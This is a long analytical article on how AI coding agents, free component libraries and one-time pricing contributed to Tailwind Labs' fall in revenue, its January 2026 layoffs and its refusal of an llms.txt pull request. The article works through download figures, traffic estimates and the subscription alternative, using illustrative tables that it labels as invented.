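| 24 July 2025 | 15.8 million | npm |
| 24 December 2025 | 23.3 million | Socket |
| 6 January 2026 | 19.6 million | Socket |
| 1 April 2026 | 75.2 million | Socket |
| 13 July 2026 | 76.2 million | Socket |
| 8 September 2026 | 91.5 million | Socket |
| 9 September 2026 | over 110 million | Wathan |

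The last two figures are only a day apart but differ by about a fifth, so these numbers are approximate, though the overall rise is far too large for that to matter. The framework took seven years to reach its first billion downloads, which Tailwind Weekly's *1 Billion Downloads* reported just before Christmas, while version 4 was in testing. At the September 2026 rate, another billion would take about nine weeks.

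The series is not a count of people. The figure dropped by 16% over the Christmas holidays and had almost quadrupled by the beginning of April, and the number of web developers can't have changed that much in that time. The figure then stayed almost flat until July, which would also be unusual if the number of users were growing.

Automated installs are the most likely reason for the rise in downloads. An agent that works in a new temporary environment for each task may download the package every time, as a server may when it rebuilds a site. If agents make more changes, installs rise even when the number of websites stays the same. In one month of early 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded 190 million downloads, or about 180 for each repository it listed as depending on Tailwind CSS. The true average is lower to the extent that Ecosyste.ms misses private projects. No published data show how many of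 the downloads came from agents, and a change in how one large service builds its customers' sites could also have caused a jump.

The count also misses some use. The instructions in *Generative UI* tell the model to load Tailwind from a web address with one line of HTML, so the resulting pages don't need an npm install.

Even when an install represents a new user, that user may be a salon owner who asked an AI agent for a booking page. The owner's site uses Tailwind CSS, but the owner has no reason to open the documentation and may never have heard of the framework.

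## 2025 to January 2026: shrinking revenue, the layoffs and the refused llms.txt file

Tailwind Labs released version 4 of the framework in January 2025, after a year in which it did very little work on the products that brought in its revenue. Wathan described that year to Bragg in *Episode 48* of the podcast Code and the Coding Coders Who Code It. The team had a usable prototype within a month but needed eleven more months to finish it, largely because of unusual cases. The site-building tool Astro, for example, ran two separate builds that couldn't exchange data, so half the classes were missing from the finished site. Updating the documentation took six people about two months of full-time work, because every CSS property has its own page and someone had to check each one.

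The company had always alternated between working on the free framework and the paid library. That used to work well, since a major release of the framework also lifted sales. Version 4 may have done the same, but not by enough to keep revenue from falling. Wathan told Bragg that revenue had been "starting to shrink a little bit" and that it was now "business season". In the same conversation he called revenue "quite stable and predictable", and he seems to have believed both for most of the year.

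### Attempts to win back buyers

Bragg interviewed Wathan half an hour after the company renamed Tailwind UI as Tailwind Plus. The new name left room for products other than components and templates. The company also moved the library from its own web domain to the one that hosts the documentation. Search engines tend to rank pages on an established site higher, and he wanted people who searched for "Tailwind navbar" to find the paid version. This could bring in buyers who weren't reading the documentation, but only if they still searched the web for a navigation bar instead of asking an assistant to write one.

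On the same day, the company launched a free email course called *Build UIs That Don't Suck*. Wathan had advised another founder to attract customers with something free, then realised that his own company wasn't doing so. In each of the course's videos, he took a common design mistake and corrected it step by step, using components from the paid library. The third email recommended Tailwind Plus and offered a discount, and the fifth promoted it more strongly.

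A few weeks later, Wathan gave the results on The Panel, a podcast hosted by founders Justin Jackson and Brian Casel. More than 15,000 people had signed up, and he estimated that 13,000 of them didn't already own the library. Of those, 25 had bought it, or about one in 500. He had hoped for seven to ten extra sales a day and got roughly one. At the full price of $299, seven to ten sales a day would have brought in $63,000 to $90,000 a month, while one a day would bring in about $9,000.

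Anyone who read the emails to the end had seen two advertisements for the product and several demonstrations of it, but almost none of them bought it. That makes it hard to blame the whole decline on lost visits to the documentation. Casel's explanation was that developers don't buy this kind of product through an email course, and he thought the videos would do more good on YouTube.

The course was the latest in a series of disappointments. Wathan listed four big commercial projects since the middle of 2023, none of which had made a difference:

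| When | Project | What it was meant to raise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | job board for companies that use Tailwind CSS | income from a new source | hardly any employers paid, and the board closed |
| 2023 to 2024 | Catalyst, the React kit | conversion rate | no change in revenue after nine months to a year of work |
| autumn 2024 | price increase from $299 to $399 | average price | no change in revenue |
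| spring 2025 | email course | conversion rate | 25 sales |

He told Bragg that the job board had probably failed because nobody thinks of themselves as a "Tailwind developer". People use the framework alongside their main tool, and employers don't hire for it.

The price test lasted two weeks. Wathan said he couldn't tell from a chart of daily sales when the price had gone up or come back down. A price one third higher brings in the same money only if a quarter of the buyers disappear, so demand was quite sensitive to price. He went back to $299 because he preferred having more customers for the same income. Casel thought two weeks was too short, and he may have been right, since a handful of team licences could distort the results.

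When the hosts asked what had changed, Wathan said conversions were decreasing. The website was getting around 10 million visitors a month. Someone on the recording also said traffic was increasing, but the transcript doesn't separate the speakers at that point. An increase is hard to reconcile with the 40% fall in traffic Wathan reported less than a year later, unless the speaker was comparing a shorter period or the count included automated visits.

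About 20,000 people had bought Tailwind UI and had nothing else to buy from the company, so Wathan planned a paid course on Tailwind CSS for the summer. He and Schoger were also about to view premises for a video studio, including an old 3,000-square-foot warehouse. Wathan considered building a subscription-based online service but thought he would hate having to manage support staff and worry about losing customers' data.

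He also wanted something to sell to large companies. He told Bragg that most customers were individuals, many of them hobbyists or people with side projects. The biggest users of the framework, such as OpenAI and Shopify, had their own designers and didn't need ready-made components. In July 2025 the company began offering sponsorships to businesses.

That autumn Wathan started a solo podcast, *Adam's Morning Walk*, in which he thought aloud about work while walking the dog. The 21 November episode, "The Tailwind business ain't what it used to be", had the summary "Revenue is way down, and my best ideas for turning it around haven't worked." Three days later he asked what the company should build with AI. He refused to believe that anyone wanted "yet another textarea-to-website generator", a tool that turns a typed description into a web page. On 2 December he talked about building a design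 tool, and a week later about why he felt he was getting slower while everyone else sped up.

### Why the fall felt like a floor

In the spring Wathan had told The Panel that revenue had "kinda" stabilised at a comfortable level, but he had not checked the figures. He recalled in Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?* that when he plotted them over the Christmas break, he found revenue was falling fairly steadily, by about $15,000 a month. If nothing changed, the company would be unable to pay its staff within six or seven months.

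A steady fall of that size is easy to miss. At $299 each, $15,000 is about 50 sales, so daily sales dropped by fewer than two copies from one month to the next, which a good week could hide. Wathan also wasn't a finance director who spent his days on spreadsheets. As long as the company could pay its bills and had money left over, he assumed that business was slower but fine.

The next table uses the real monthly fall of $15,000 and a six-month deadline. The other figures are invented, including costs of $150,000 a month.

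| Month | Revenue | Fall from previous month | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the forecast | $420,000 | 3.4% | $270,000 |
| 6 months before | $330,000 | 4.3% | $180,000 |
| Forecast | $240,000 | 5.9% | $90,000 |
| 3 months after | $195,000 | 7.1% | $45,000 |
| 6 months after | $150,000 | 9.1% | $0 |
| 7 months after | $135,000 | 10.0% | −$15,000 |
| 9 months after | $105,000 | 12.5% | −$45,000 |

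In the year before the forecast, this company loses 43% of its revenue and two-thirds of its surplus, but it pays everyone on time every month. In the seventh month after the forecast, sales fall by the usual $15,000, but now the company has to take that money out of savings. By the twelfth month, the losses total $315,000.

Wathan compared the shrinking revenue to a frog not noticing that its water is heating up. He told Startups for the Rest of Us that the change feels "very black and white", because everything is fine until suddenly there isn't enough money to pay people.

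Tailwind Labs was probably still making a profit in December 2025, when it decided to lay people off. Wathan told Tighten that expenses would exceed revenue in six months. If that was right and revenue was falling by $15,000 a month, it was still about $90,000 a month above costs. But elsewhere he described the same deadline as the point when he couldn't make payroll. If he was counting on savings to cover some of those months, the surplus was smaller.

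### The layoffs of 6 January

Tailwind Labs had never raised money from investors, which could have covered its losses while it looked for a new product, and Wathan didn't want to borrow. He also didn't think it made sense for the founders to pay salaries out of what they had earned in better years. He argued that this would only keep people in jobs at a business that wasn't working when they could be starting somewhere else.

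He had been trying to turn the business around for two years, and he concluded that he couldn't control whether the next attempt worked. If he kept the whole team and hoped for a recovery, he might one day have to tell everyone that the money had run out and there was nothing left for severance. That worried him most, and he said he couldn't have lived with it. Cutting costs early let him give people a generous payment and time to find new jobs.

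On 6 January 2026 the company laid off three of its four engineers, reducing its staff from eight people to five. Wathan also told Tighten that five remained, but TBPN Digest's *Tailwind CSS lays off team after AI coding agents cause 80% revenue decline* (2026) listed only four, three founders and one engineer. Schoger and Reinink both stayed. In interviews after the layoffs, Wathan said that Schoger worked at his house three days a week and that he and Reinink had just been moving the *Refactoring UI* shop to a new payment system.

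Wathan announced the cut as 75% of the engineering team because he thought that saying "3 people" undersold the impact, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*. The percentage was accurate, but some of the press dropped the word "engineering". The headline of Neowin's *Tailwind lays off 75% employees as AI kills majority of its revenue* applied the figure to the whole company, which had lost three of its eight people, or 38%.

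Cutting costs delays the point at which revenue no longer covers them, but it doesn't stop revenue from falling. In the example above, if each of the three engineers had cost $15,000 a month, their departure would cut monthly costs to $105,000, and revenue would fall to the level of costs in the ninth month instead of the sixth. Wathan understood this, and told Tighten that the company would be in a good place as long as some of its current projects started to turn things around.

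The next day he released a 33-minute episode of his podcast, "We had six months left". In it he said that the situation was much worse than he had realised and that revenue was "not stabilizing at all" (Gooding, 2026, *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*). He called himself an idiot for building a framework that everyone used without finding a way for it to support eight people. He spent the last few minutes recommending the three engineers to other employers, describing what each was good at and offering references.

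Wathan recorded the episode for the small audience that followed his dog walks. Most people heard about the layoffs from an argument on GitHub.

### What pull request 2388 proposed

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files. Anyone can submit one to a public project, and the maintainers read and discuss it, then either merge it into the project or close it. Tailwind's documentation is a separate public project on GitHub.

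A developer with the username quantizor opened pull request 2388 on 18 November 2025, according to Gooding. Neowin's report and *Tailwind: Suffering From Success*, on Sebin's Blog, also place it in November. Wathan later told Tighten that the pull request had been open for "like six months", but by early January it was only about seven weeks old.

The request asked for an llms.txt file, a plain-text version of a website's content for language models. *Web Standards 2026*, by xeland314, notes that Jeremy Howard, of the AI group fast.ai, proposed the format in September 2024. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and web pages are full of menus, scripts and advertisements. An llms.txt file omits these, so the model can take in more of the content.

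A standard `llms.txt` file is closer to a table of contents. specification.website's *llms.txt* describes a heading with the site's name, a short summary, and lists of links to pages in Markdown, a simple text format. Some sites also publish the pages themselves as one long document. The drawing-software company tldraw publishes an index as `llms.txt` and its articles, release notes and examples as `llms-full.txt`, according to its *LLM documentation*.

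Quantizor's version would have put everything in the first file. kevlened's *GitHub Pull Request Proposes LLM-Optimized Documentation Endpoint for Tailwind CSS* summarises it as a text-only copy of all the documentation pages, joined end to end. According to the description preserved in Walker's *feat* (2026), the website would have generated the text from the files its writers already edited.

An agent might need such a file to work with version 4, for example, which moved custom colours from a JavaScript configuration file into CSS. If the developer of the hairdressers' booking software asks an agent to make the buttons the company's purple, a model that learned mostly from older code may create a JavaScript configuration file, which version 4 ignores unless the project explicitly loads it.

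An agent with access to llms.txt could instead proceed like this:

1. It looks at the project's list of packages and finds that the site uses version 4.
2. It requests `/llms.txt` from Tailwind's website and gets the text of the documentation.
3. It searches the text for custom colours and puts the relevant passage into the model's input.
4. The model writes the setting in the new form, then uses the class `bg-brand` on the buttons.

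The setting itself takes three lines:

```css
@theme {
  --color-brand: #6b21a8;
}
```

The developer sees purple buttons and has no reason to visit the site. Agents could already do most of this by downloading an ordinary documentation page and discarding the menus and scripts. The llms.txt file would have made the process faster and less error-prone.

Wathan told Tighten that users also often asked for Markdown copies of the pages to paste into a chatbot. On the existing website, they had to open each page and copy its contents by hand.

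### The dispute in the thread

Tailwind Labs didn't respond for several weeks. The contributor tagged employees to ask for a review, and other users asked about the delay. Wathan told Tighten that he had ignored the request on purpose. He was already stressed about traffic, and the feature would give people less reason to visit the site. He thought it was good for users but bad for the business, and he hated how that put "you against your customers".

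Someone left an impatient comment just as he was laying people off. He replied that he had more important things to do, such as making the business sustainable. He added that making the docs easier for language models to read "just means less traffic to our docs", so fewer people would learn about the paid products. "We may add this one day but closing for now," he wrote.

Some users objected. In a comment quoted by kevlened, one user argued that making the software as easy as possible to fit into people's work was "paramount" if Wathan wanted to make money from it. The user PaulRBerg accused Wathan of hiding his real motive, because Tailwind Labs already gave its sponsors an AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions for coding agents. Wathan answered on 7 January with the comment that became famous, which *adamwathan commented on Jan 7, 2026* (Weichart, 2026) reproduces in full.

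It includes the statement "Traffic to our docs is down about 40% from early 2023" and, further down, a reply telling a user called mtsears4 that "our revenue is down close to 80%".

Wathan gave a starting date for the fall in traffic but not for the fall in revenue. He was probably comparing revenue with the same period, because it peaked in early 2023. The numbers are also approximate. In "We had six months left", he said traffic was down "like 40% or something from peak" and the framework was about three times as popular as it had been at that peak. When the host of Startups for the Rest of Us later recalled a fall in revenue of maybe 70%, Wathan didn't correct the figure.

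If both figures start from early 2023, the company was earning a third as much per visit as before, because it had 20% of the revenue from 60% of the visits. At that rate, revenue would have reached only a third of its peak even if every lost visitor had come back. Protecting the remaining traffic had some value, but it couldn't have restored the business.

Wathan replied to PaulRBerg that AGENTS.md had nothing to do with the documentation. It was a short file of his own opinions about how to write Tailwind code, and he resented the accusation. The distinction is fair, because an agent could not look up a class in the file, so a free copy of the documentation would hardly have replaced it. But PaulRBerg was right that the company had begun to charge for something that helped agents write better Tailwind code.

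### Would the file have cost sales?

Wathan was right about the direction of the effect. A person who copies a documentation page into a chatbot has to visit the page first and may notice the advertisement. With llms.txt, the same person could give the chatbot a file without visiting the site. An advertisement inside the file would reach the model, but the model can't buy anything and might not include the offer in its answers.

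He probably overestimated the size of the effect. The file could only take away visits that people were still making. It would not have affected developers whose assistants could already supply the class names from training, or whose agents were already downloading the pages. Traffic had fallen by 40% without the file. In the invented example above, revenue at the time of the forecast was $240,000 a month, and the file would have had to remove about 6% of the remaining visits by potential buyers to do as much damage as one ordinary month of decline.

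Gooding similarly called the file "largely symbolic" because models could already read the documentation by crawling the web. This is slightly overstated, since the file would have helped with recent changes such as version 4's configuration. But coding agents could find the same information on the website with slightly more trouble.

The critics assumed that more users brought more sales, which had been true for Tailwind Labs until 2023. By 2026, new users often did not read the documentation. Wathan told mtsears4 that he agreed "in spirit" but that there was currently "no correlation" between making Tailwind easier to use and being able to fund it. By his own figures, revenue had fallen by nearly 80% while the framework grew, so ease of use and popularity were no longer enough to bring in money.

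The rule can still work for a company that sells something else. Gooding's example is Nuxt, a toolkit for building websites. After the hosting company Vercel acquired it, Nuxt made its paid component library free and provided an llms.txt file for AI agents. Vercel can earn money when people put more websites online, even if agents build them. Tailwind Labs earned nothing from an additional website unless somebody bought a component or template for it.

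A better argument for accepting the request was that if agents kept writing outdated Tailwind code, some developers might eventually switch to a framework that agents handled better, and the company would need those developers for any product it sold later. This is plausible, but the benefit would have taken years, and Wathan thought he had six months. The file also wasn't urgent, because models were already using Tailwind without it.

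On the forum Hacker News, where the story drew 635 comments, many people thought the llms.txt file was beside the point. In replies to a post by Simon Willison, one person wrote that the company needed a sales strategy "beyond hoping people read the docs" and warned that relying on the documentation gave the company a reason to make the framework harder to understand. Another said there were many other ways to reach customers and that Tailwind should replace its marketing staff. The company didn't really have marketing staff, and Wathan had told The Panel in the spring that it did "basically" no deliberate marketing.

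A developer called esperent asked where this marketing was supposed to happen. He had spent years building interfaces and knew Tailwind well, but he had just built a whole interface with coding agents without looking at a single class, opening the documentation or visiting the website. The agents had added shadcn/ui, the free component collection, on their own. Even if an advertisement had reached him, he would have seen no reason to pay for components he already had.

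His experience counts against both sides of the argument about llms.txt. The refusal didn't lead him to visit the documentation, and he didn't become a customer even though he found Tailwind easy to use.

Wathan wrote that he could "totally see the value" in the file and wanted to find a way to offer documentation for language models without making the company's position worse. He was nervous about adding it before he had solved that problem, and he couldn't justify spending time on it the day after losing three-quarters of his engineers. The request stayed closed. Wathan left a last note thanking people for their support and added, "We'll figure it out I'm sure." After hundreds of comments, many of them supportive, the maintainers locked the thread because it had become too heated.

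## How much of the fall in revenue AI explains

On GitHub, Wathan blamed the layoffs on "the brutal impact AI has had on our business". He was more cautious in later interviews. He told Startups for the Rest of Us in March 2026 that AI was "a big part of the story" but not necessarily all of it. He also told Tighten that he didn't think it was "quite as black and white" as people losing their jobs because of AI.

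He had already named AI as one cause before the layoffs, so it wasn't an excuse he came up with afterward. In April 2025, the hosts of The Panel asked him why fewer visitors were buying. He listed free alternatives, AI, a product that people buy only once, and a market in which nearly everyone had already heard of Tailwind.

### Fewer visits, and less money from each

Between early 2023 and January 2026, traffic to the documentation fell by 40% and revenue fell by 80%, so each visit brought in about a third as much as before. If revenue per visit had stayed the same, revenue would have fallen by only 40%.

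Lost visits account for 40 of the 80 points, or half of the fall, if they are counted first. If the fall in the value of a visit is counted first, revenue drops from 100 to 33, and the lost visits then take it from 33 to 20, only 13 points. Neither order is more correct, so a fair method is to average the two results. The table does this for the 80% fall and for the 70% fall that Rob Walling, the host of Startups for the Rest of Us, recalled in his interview with Wathan.

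| | Revenue down 80% | Revenue down 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left | 60 | 60 |
| Revenue left | 20 | 30 |
| Value of a visit | one-third of what it was | half of what it was |
| Share of the fall due to fewer visits | 33% | 43% |
| Share due to less revenue per visit | 67% | 57% |

On either figure, more than half of the loss came from visits that no longer earned as much.

There is little data behind this. Wathan did not say which month he measured the 80% fall in revenue from. If he compared December with his best month ever, the fall from an ordinary month in early 2023 would be smaller.

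Total visits are also a poor measure of potential customers. On The Panel, Casel wondered how many of the site's 10 million monthly visitors were people like him, who came "all the time" to check the documentation. Suppose that only newcomers buy, and that they made 30 of the original 100 visits and 10 of the remaining 60. Visits by potential customers would then have fallen by two-thirds, and revenue per newcomer's visit by 40%. The same averaging method would attribute 67% of the fall in revenue to lost visits, instead of 33%.

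Tailwind Labs could check this if it kept records of first-time visitors, but it hasn't published any. Even with those records, it couldn't tell whether any drop in first-time visits happened because assistants answered newcomers' questions or because there were fewer newcomers.

### An estimate of peak revenue

Tailwind Labs hasn't published its monthly revenue either, but Wathan's figures allow a rough estimate. If the monthly fall of about $15,000 that he found in December 2025 had been the same since January 2023, revenue would have dropped by 35 × $15,000, or $525,000. That loss was 80% of the peak:

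peak = $525,000 ÷ 0.8 = about $656,000 a month

If revenue fell 80%, it would have dropped from about $660,000 a month at the peak to $131,000 a month by December 2025. With a 70% fall, it would have dropped from $750,000 a month to $225,000.

The peak is consistent with earlier figures, though it may be too low. In *2020 year in review*, Wathan (2020) wrote that the company was "reliably doing mid-seven figures per year", which might mean $4 million to $6 million, or $330,000 to $500,000 a month. About $600,000 of that year's revenue came from *Refactoring UI*. According to Hackers Incorporated, the business doubled after it switched to all-access pricing in the summer of 2022. Doubling the bottom of the 2020 range gives $660,000 a month, but sales had probably grown between 2020 and the switch.

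The estimate also seems consistent with Wathan's hopes for his email course. If revenue fell steadily each month, it would have been about $250,000 in April 2025, or 28 sales a day at $299 each. He had hoped the course would add seven to ten sales a day, an increase of 25 to 36%, which would fit his description of "a big impact".

Salaries suggest the peak was higher. Tailwind Labs' 2024 job advertisement *Design Engineer* offered $275,000 a year, and four engineers on that salary would cost $92,000 a month. Wathan told Tighten that expenses would exceed revenue in about six months, but monthly revenue of $131,000 would fall below the engineers' pay alone in less than three. For his estimate to be right, December's revenue must have been at least $182,000. If that was 20% of peak revenue, the peak was about $900,000 a month, or nearly $11 million a year.

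Other explanations could also resolve the conflict. Wathan may have counted savings towards the six months, or the other engineers may have earned less than the advertised salary. The 70% fall would also fit, since it leaves enough revenue to cover the engineers and some other costs. A peak between $650,000 and $900,000 a month seems most likely.

In the automatic transcript of The Panel, Wathan refers to about 20,000 people who had bought Tailwind UI, which doesn't fit the company's revenue. At $299 each, they would have paid about $6 million, little more than the company's revenue for 2020 alone. Even if some bought team licences, the true number of customers was probably much higher. Either the transcript is wrong or he was speaking loosely.

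### Running out of new customers

Wathan thinks Tailwind CSS had saturated its market by 2025. He told The Panel that "if you make websites, you know what Tailwind is." He joked that world population growth now limited his revenue.

Casel saw the same thing from outside the company. He was developing a set of paid components for Rails, a toolkit for building web applications, and surveyed developers who might buy them. Most were comfortable with Tailwind, and the rest knew it but had decided against it. Wathan thought he was unlikely to win those developers over.

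This appears to contradict Wathan's statement in January 2026 that Tailwind was "growing faster than it ever has". Both can be true if he was measuring growth by installs, which coding agents can increase without any new users.

A saturated market hurts a company much more if its customers can't buy again. Tailwind Labs' customers paid once, but some thought they had subscriptions. Wathan said companies would email to cancel, and his team would reply that they had no subscription.

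Customers who buy out of goodwill also tend to pay only once. In PodRocket's *Tailwind Layoffs, Cloudflare Buys Astro* (2026), a discussion among web developers, Jack Herrington said he had bought the library mainly to support Tailwind and had used the templates "once or twice". He had never really needed the product, so an AI assistant hadn't replaced it for him, but he also had no reason to pay again.

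The best evidence for saturation is that sales of *Refactoring UI* doubled when the company advertised the book beside the documentation. Wathan thought this worked because the documentation's readers hadn't seen the book's website. The email course, by contrast, had advertised Tailwind Plus to people who had probably already noticed it and decided not to buy. Wathan didn't say when the book advertisement first appeared, so it may have reached a larger audience than the course did. Still, advertisements beside the documentation could evidently sell a product that was new to its readers.

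Saturation doesn't explain the fall in traffic well. A framework that stops gaining users should keep roughly the same traffic, unless its users need the documentation less as they gain practice. Other sites for programmers lost readers too. Wathan told Tighten about a chart in which Stack Overflow's traffic had fallen back to its level when the forum launched. Stack Overflow covers programming in general, so Tailwind running out of new users can't have caused that fall. AI is the obvious factor common to both sites' declines.

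### Free components and a slow-growing library

By 2026, developers had many free alternatives to Tailwind Plus, the best known being shadcn/ui. Paige Niedringhaus, another guest on PodRocket, said there were so many good free libraries that paying for Tailwind's was "a really hard sell". She doesn't like Tailwind and prefers ordinary CSS, so she was never a likely customer. But Wathan also put free alternatives at the top of his list in April 2025.

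Free libraries would have taken some sales even without AI. A developer who found shadcn/ui in 2023 could install a well-made button by hand and had one less reason to spend $299. By 2025, AI was helping to distribute the free libraries. Coding agents often chose shadcn/ui on their own, so developers could end up using it without comparing products. The loss of such a sale can't sensibly be attributed to AI or the free library alone, because removing either might have saved it.

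The company may also have neglected its paid products. Tailwind UI launched in February 2020 with just over 150 examples and grew by about 19 a month to 344 by the end of December. By April 2025 it had around 600, according to Wathan's rough count on The Panel, an average of about five more a month. The comparison is a little unfair because the team also made templates and Catalyst in those years, but it spent most of 2024 on version 4 of the free framework.

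Marketing had also slowed. When Jackson looked at the company's YouTube channel during the recording, he found one new video, which had 70,000 views after three weeks. The one before it was a year old and had 352,000. He also noticed that the website had only two small links to Tailwind Plus.

But more work on the library might not have helped. Catalyst was meant to fill the most obvious gap in the range, and it hadn't changed revenue. Existing all-access customers paid nothing for additions, so another 200 components would also have had to attract new buyers to earn back their cost.

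### Salaries and Google

Critics pointed to the company's costs. Go Make Things' *When the tech leopard eats your face* expressed limited sympathy for the engineers who lost their jobs because, judging by the job advertisements, they had earned $275,000 a year. The company hired people as independent contractors and didn't provide health insurance, so salary was most of the cost of each engineer.

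High salaries can't explain why customers stopped buying, but they do shorten the time a company can survive falling revenue. If four engineers had earned half the advertised salary, the company would have saved about $46,000 a month. With revenue falling by $15,000 a month, it would have reached the same crisis only three months later. Laying off three engineers on full salary saved about $69,000 a month, which offset less than five months of decline.

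Google search is a more plausible cause, since many developers used to reach the documentation through it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Tailwind CSS Lets Go 75% Of Engineers After 40% Traffic Drop* (2026) originally blamed Google in its headline. Its writer assumed nothing else could have had such a devastating effect, and suspected AI Overviews, the AI-written answers Google places above its search results. But Wathan hadn't mentioned Google, so the writer changed "Google" to "AI" in the headline and asked him for confirmation.

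Google's AI Overviews may well have made the decline worse, but they can't have started it, because Google introduced them to the US public in May 2024, more than a year after Tailwind's traffic began to fall. A developer who reads an AI Overview instead of opening the documentation is also getting the answer from AI, so Google would be a separate explanation only if it had started ranking Tailwind's pages lower, which nobody involved has suggested.

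### What the timing implies

ChatGPT was only a few weeks old when revenue peaked, and coding agents didn't become common until 2025. If AI had been the only cause, revenue should have fallen slowly at first and faster later.

Whether it did depends on the peak. The next table compares two possible paths, both ending with revenue falling by $15,000 a month and down 80% in total. In the first, revenue falls by $15,000 every month. The second starts from the higher peak of $900,000 and assumes the fall slowed to $15,000 a month after 2023. These are estimates, not the company's accounts.

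| Month | Steady fall | Change over the period | Steeper start | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $656,000 | | $900,000 | |
| December 2023 | $491,000 | −25% | $540,000 | −40% |
| December 2024 | $311,000 | −37% | $360,000 | −33% |
| December 2025 | $131,000 | −58% | $180,000 | −50% |

On the steady path, the company loses a growing share of its remaining revenue each year, as one would expect if AI were gradually taking over. On the steeper path, half of the total loss happens in 2023, when AI was at its weakest.

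Wathan's memories fit the steeper path slightly better. He told Startups for the Rest of Us that revenue had "dropped off" after a booming period and then seemed to level off. The new pricing may also have made the peak unusually high. When the company introduced all-access and the first templates in 2022, existing Tailwind users had something new to buy, and many probably bought it within a few months. If so, revenue would have fallen somewhat even without ChatGPT.

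Herrington remembered a much more sudden collapse. He said Wathan had told him at a conference in 2024 that the company had so much money he didn't know what to do with it. A year later the business was unsustainable. Herrington suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, a very capable model, might have been responsible, but it came out in November 2025, when revenue had been falling for almost three years. On both paths, the company was still earning over $400,000 a month in mid-2024, several times the cost of its engineers, so Wathan could easily have felt rich while sales were falling.

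AI probably caused a minority of the losses in 2023 and most of them in 2025. Over the whole period, with an 80% fall in revenue, fewer visits account for about a third of the loss and lower revenue per visit for about two-thirds. If AI caused 90% of the loss from fewer visits and half of the loss from lower revenue per visit, it explains 63% of the total. If it caused half of the first and a quarter of the second, it explains 33%. These percentages are guesses, but the early decline and the free libraries are evidence against a much higher total, and the lost traffic is evidence against a much lower one.

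### Would a yearly fee have saved the business?

Long before the layoffs, Walling and another founder, Ruben Gamez, discussed the case for lifetime pricing that Wathan had made on his own podcast. They did so in the Startups for the Rest of Us episode *Lifetime Plans vs Subscriptions, Testing an Idea With a Landing Page*. Walling has preferred recurring revenue since the 2008 financial crisis, when he owned businesses that relied on one-time sales and his revenue fell by 90% from one month to the next.

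In the March 2026 interview, he suggested that Tailwind Labs could have charged $399 upfront and another $399 every year. Customers who stopped paying would have kept everything they had but received no more updates or support. This plan answers Wathan's objection that subscribers would download everything, cancel and return only occasionally, because each return would cost another $399. Both men thought a monthly fee would have failed.

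Wathan had always pictured a much lower yearly price. On The Panel, he imagined charging $100 a year and losing every customer before the third year, which would bring in at most $200 per customer instead of $299. He conceded to Walling that a yearly fee "could have worked", but still thought fewer people would have bought and the company would have earned less overall.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Each year, a company attracts fewer people willing to pay $300 once. If it charged $300 a year instead, only half as many would sign up, and half of all subscribers would renew each year.

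| Year | One-time buyers | One-time revenue | Paying subscribers | Subscription revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $3,000,000 | 5,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | $2,400,000 | 6,500 | $1,950,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | $1,500,000 | 5,750 | $1,725,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | $600,000 | 3,875 | $1,162,500 |
| Total | 25,000 | $7,500,000 | | $6,337,500 |

One-time sales bring in over a million dollars more in total than subscriptions, as Wathan expected. But one-time revenue falls by 80%, while subscription revenue ends only 40% below its best year, as Walling expected. In the fourth year, the subscription business earns almost twice as much as the one-time business and can afford a larger team.

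Wathan also objected that customers who now preferred to generate designs with AI "would have canceled anyways." If, because of AI, only a fifth of subscribers renewed in the fourth year, revenue that year would be $645,000, barely more than from one-time sales. The company would have given up revenue in its best years for almost no gain.

Neither Wathan nor Walling could prove his case. According to the notes for Hackers Incorporated, switching to lifetime pricing turned Build UI, a product run by two of Wathan's friends, "from a grind into an instant success". That supports Wathan's view that people buy more readily when they pay once, but lifetime pricing is supposed to do well at the start, so early success is little evidence of how sales will hold up in the fourth year. Walling knew of three founders in a chat group who said after the layoffs that they would have paid annually. He didn't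 give this much weight, and such claims are easy to make once nobody can collect the money.

Nobody can now find out how many people would have subscribed in 2021 or renewed in 2025, and Wathan told Walling that he can't go back and run the experiment. His price test doesn't help because it compared two one-time prices.

Wathan and Walling mostly agreed about business customers. Wathan said he probably could have charged teams a subscription from the start, and that this might have made "a pretty substantial difference". Companies are less put off by yearly fees, and they need to manage access as staff come and go. If 1,000 teams had renewed at $979 a year, that would have brought in about $82,000 a month, nearly enough to pay four engineers. The company hasn't said how many team licences it sold. Walling would have gone further and offered larger companies a package with more support for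 $5,000 or $10,000 a year. Wathan agreed that he probably should have done something like that earlier, and admitted he had taken "an irrational amount of pride" in living off an ordinary product.

### Other companies that sell components

If saturation or one-time pricing had been the main problem, companies with smaller audiences or yearly fees should have done better. Walling's fund, TinySeed, invests in small software companies, including two to four that sell components to developers. He said AI was hurting them badly too, because people no longer think about buying a component when AI can write all the code. Some of them earn quite a bit from yearly plans that cost mid-sized companies $5,000 or $10,000. These companies probably hadn't saturated their markets as Tailwind had, so their trouble is good evidence that AI did real damage. But Walling didn't name them or say how much revenue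 they had lost, and his sample is tiny.

Casel was preparing to sell his Rails components when he spoke to Wathan in April 2025. He planned to charge for an annual licence and expected many customers to leave after the first year. The podcast's website now lists him as working on Builder Methods and Agent OS and doesn't mention the components. He may simply have found something he liked better.

The makers of Flowbite, a component library for Tailwind CSS, published figures for their next product in *TypeUI*, their launch announcement on Product Hunt. The product, also called TypeUI, is a subscription service that gives coding agents written design instructions and prompts so that the pages they generate look better. The founders said that competing products from Google, Anthropic and Vercel had made them fear they had no chance. After about six months of work, they had 10,000 users and about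 $2,500 a month in recurring revenue, an average of 25 cents per user. They didn't disclose what had happened to Flowbite's own sales. TypeUI's monthly revenue was one-sixth of the monthly decline in Tailwind Labs' revenue.

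## An economic model of open source when AI agents choose the software

If AI also hurt other companies that sell components, the trouble at Tailwind Labs may be an early case of a general problem. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a paper by Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann, argues that it is. The paper came out in January 2026, the month of the layoffs, and cites Wathan's comment on GitHub. Koren is an economist at Central European University in Vienna. The Centre for Economic Policy Research has since issued the paper in its discussion series.

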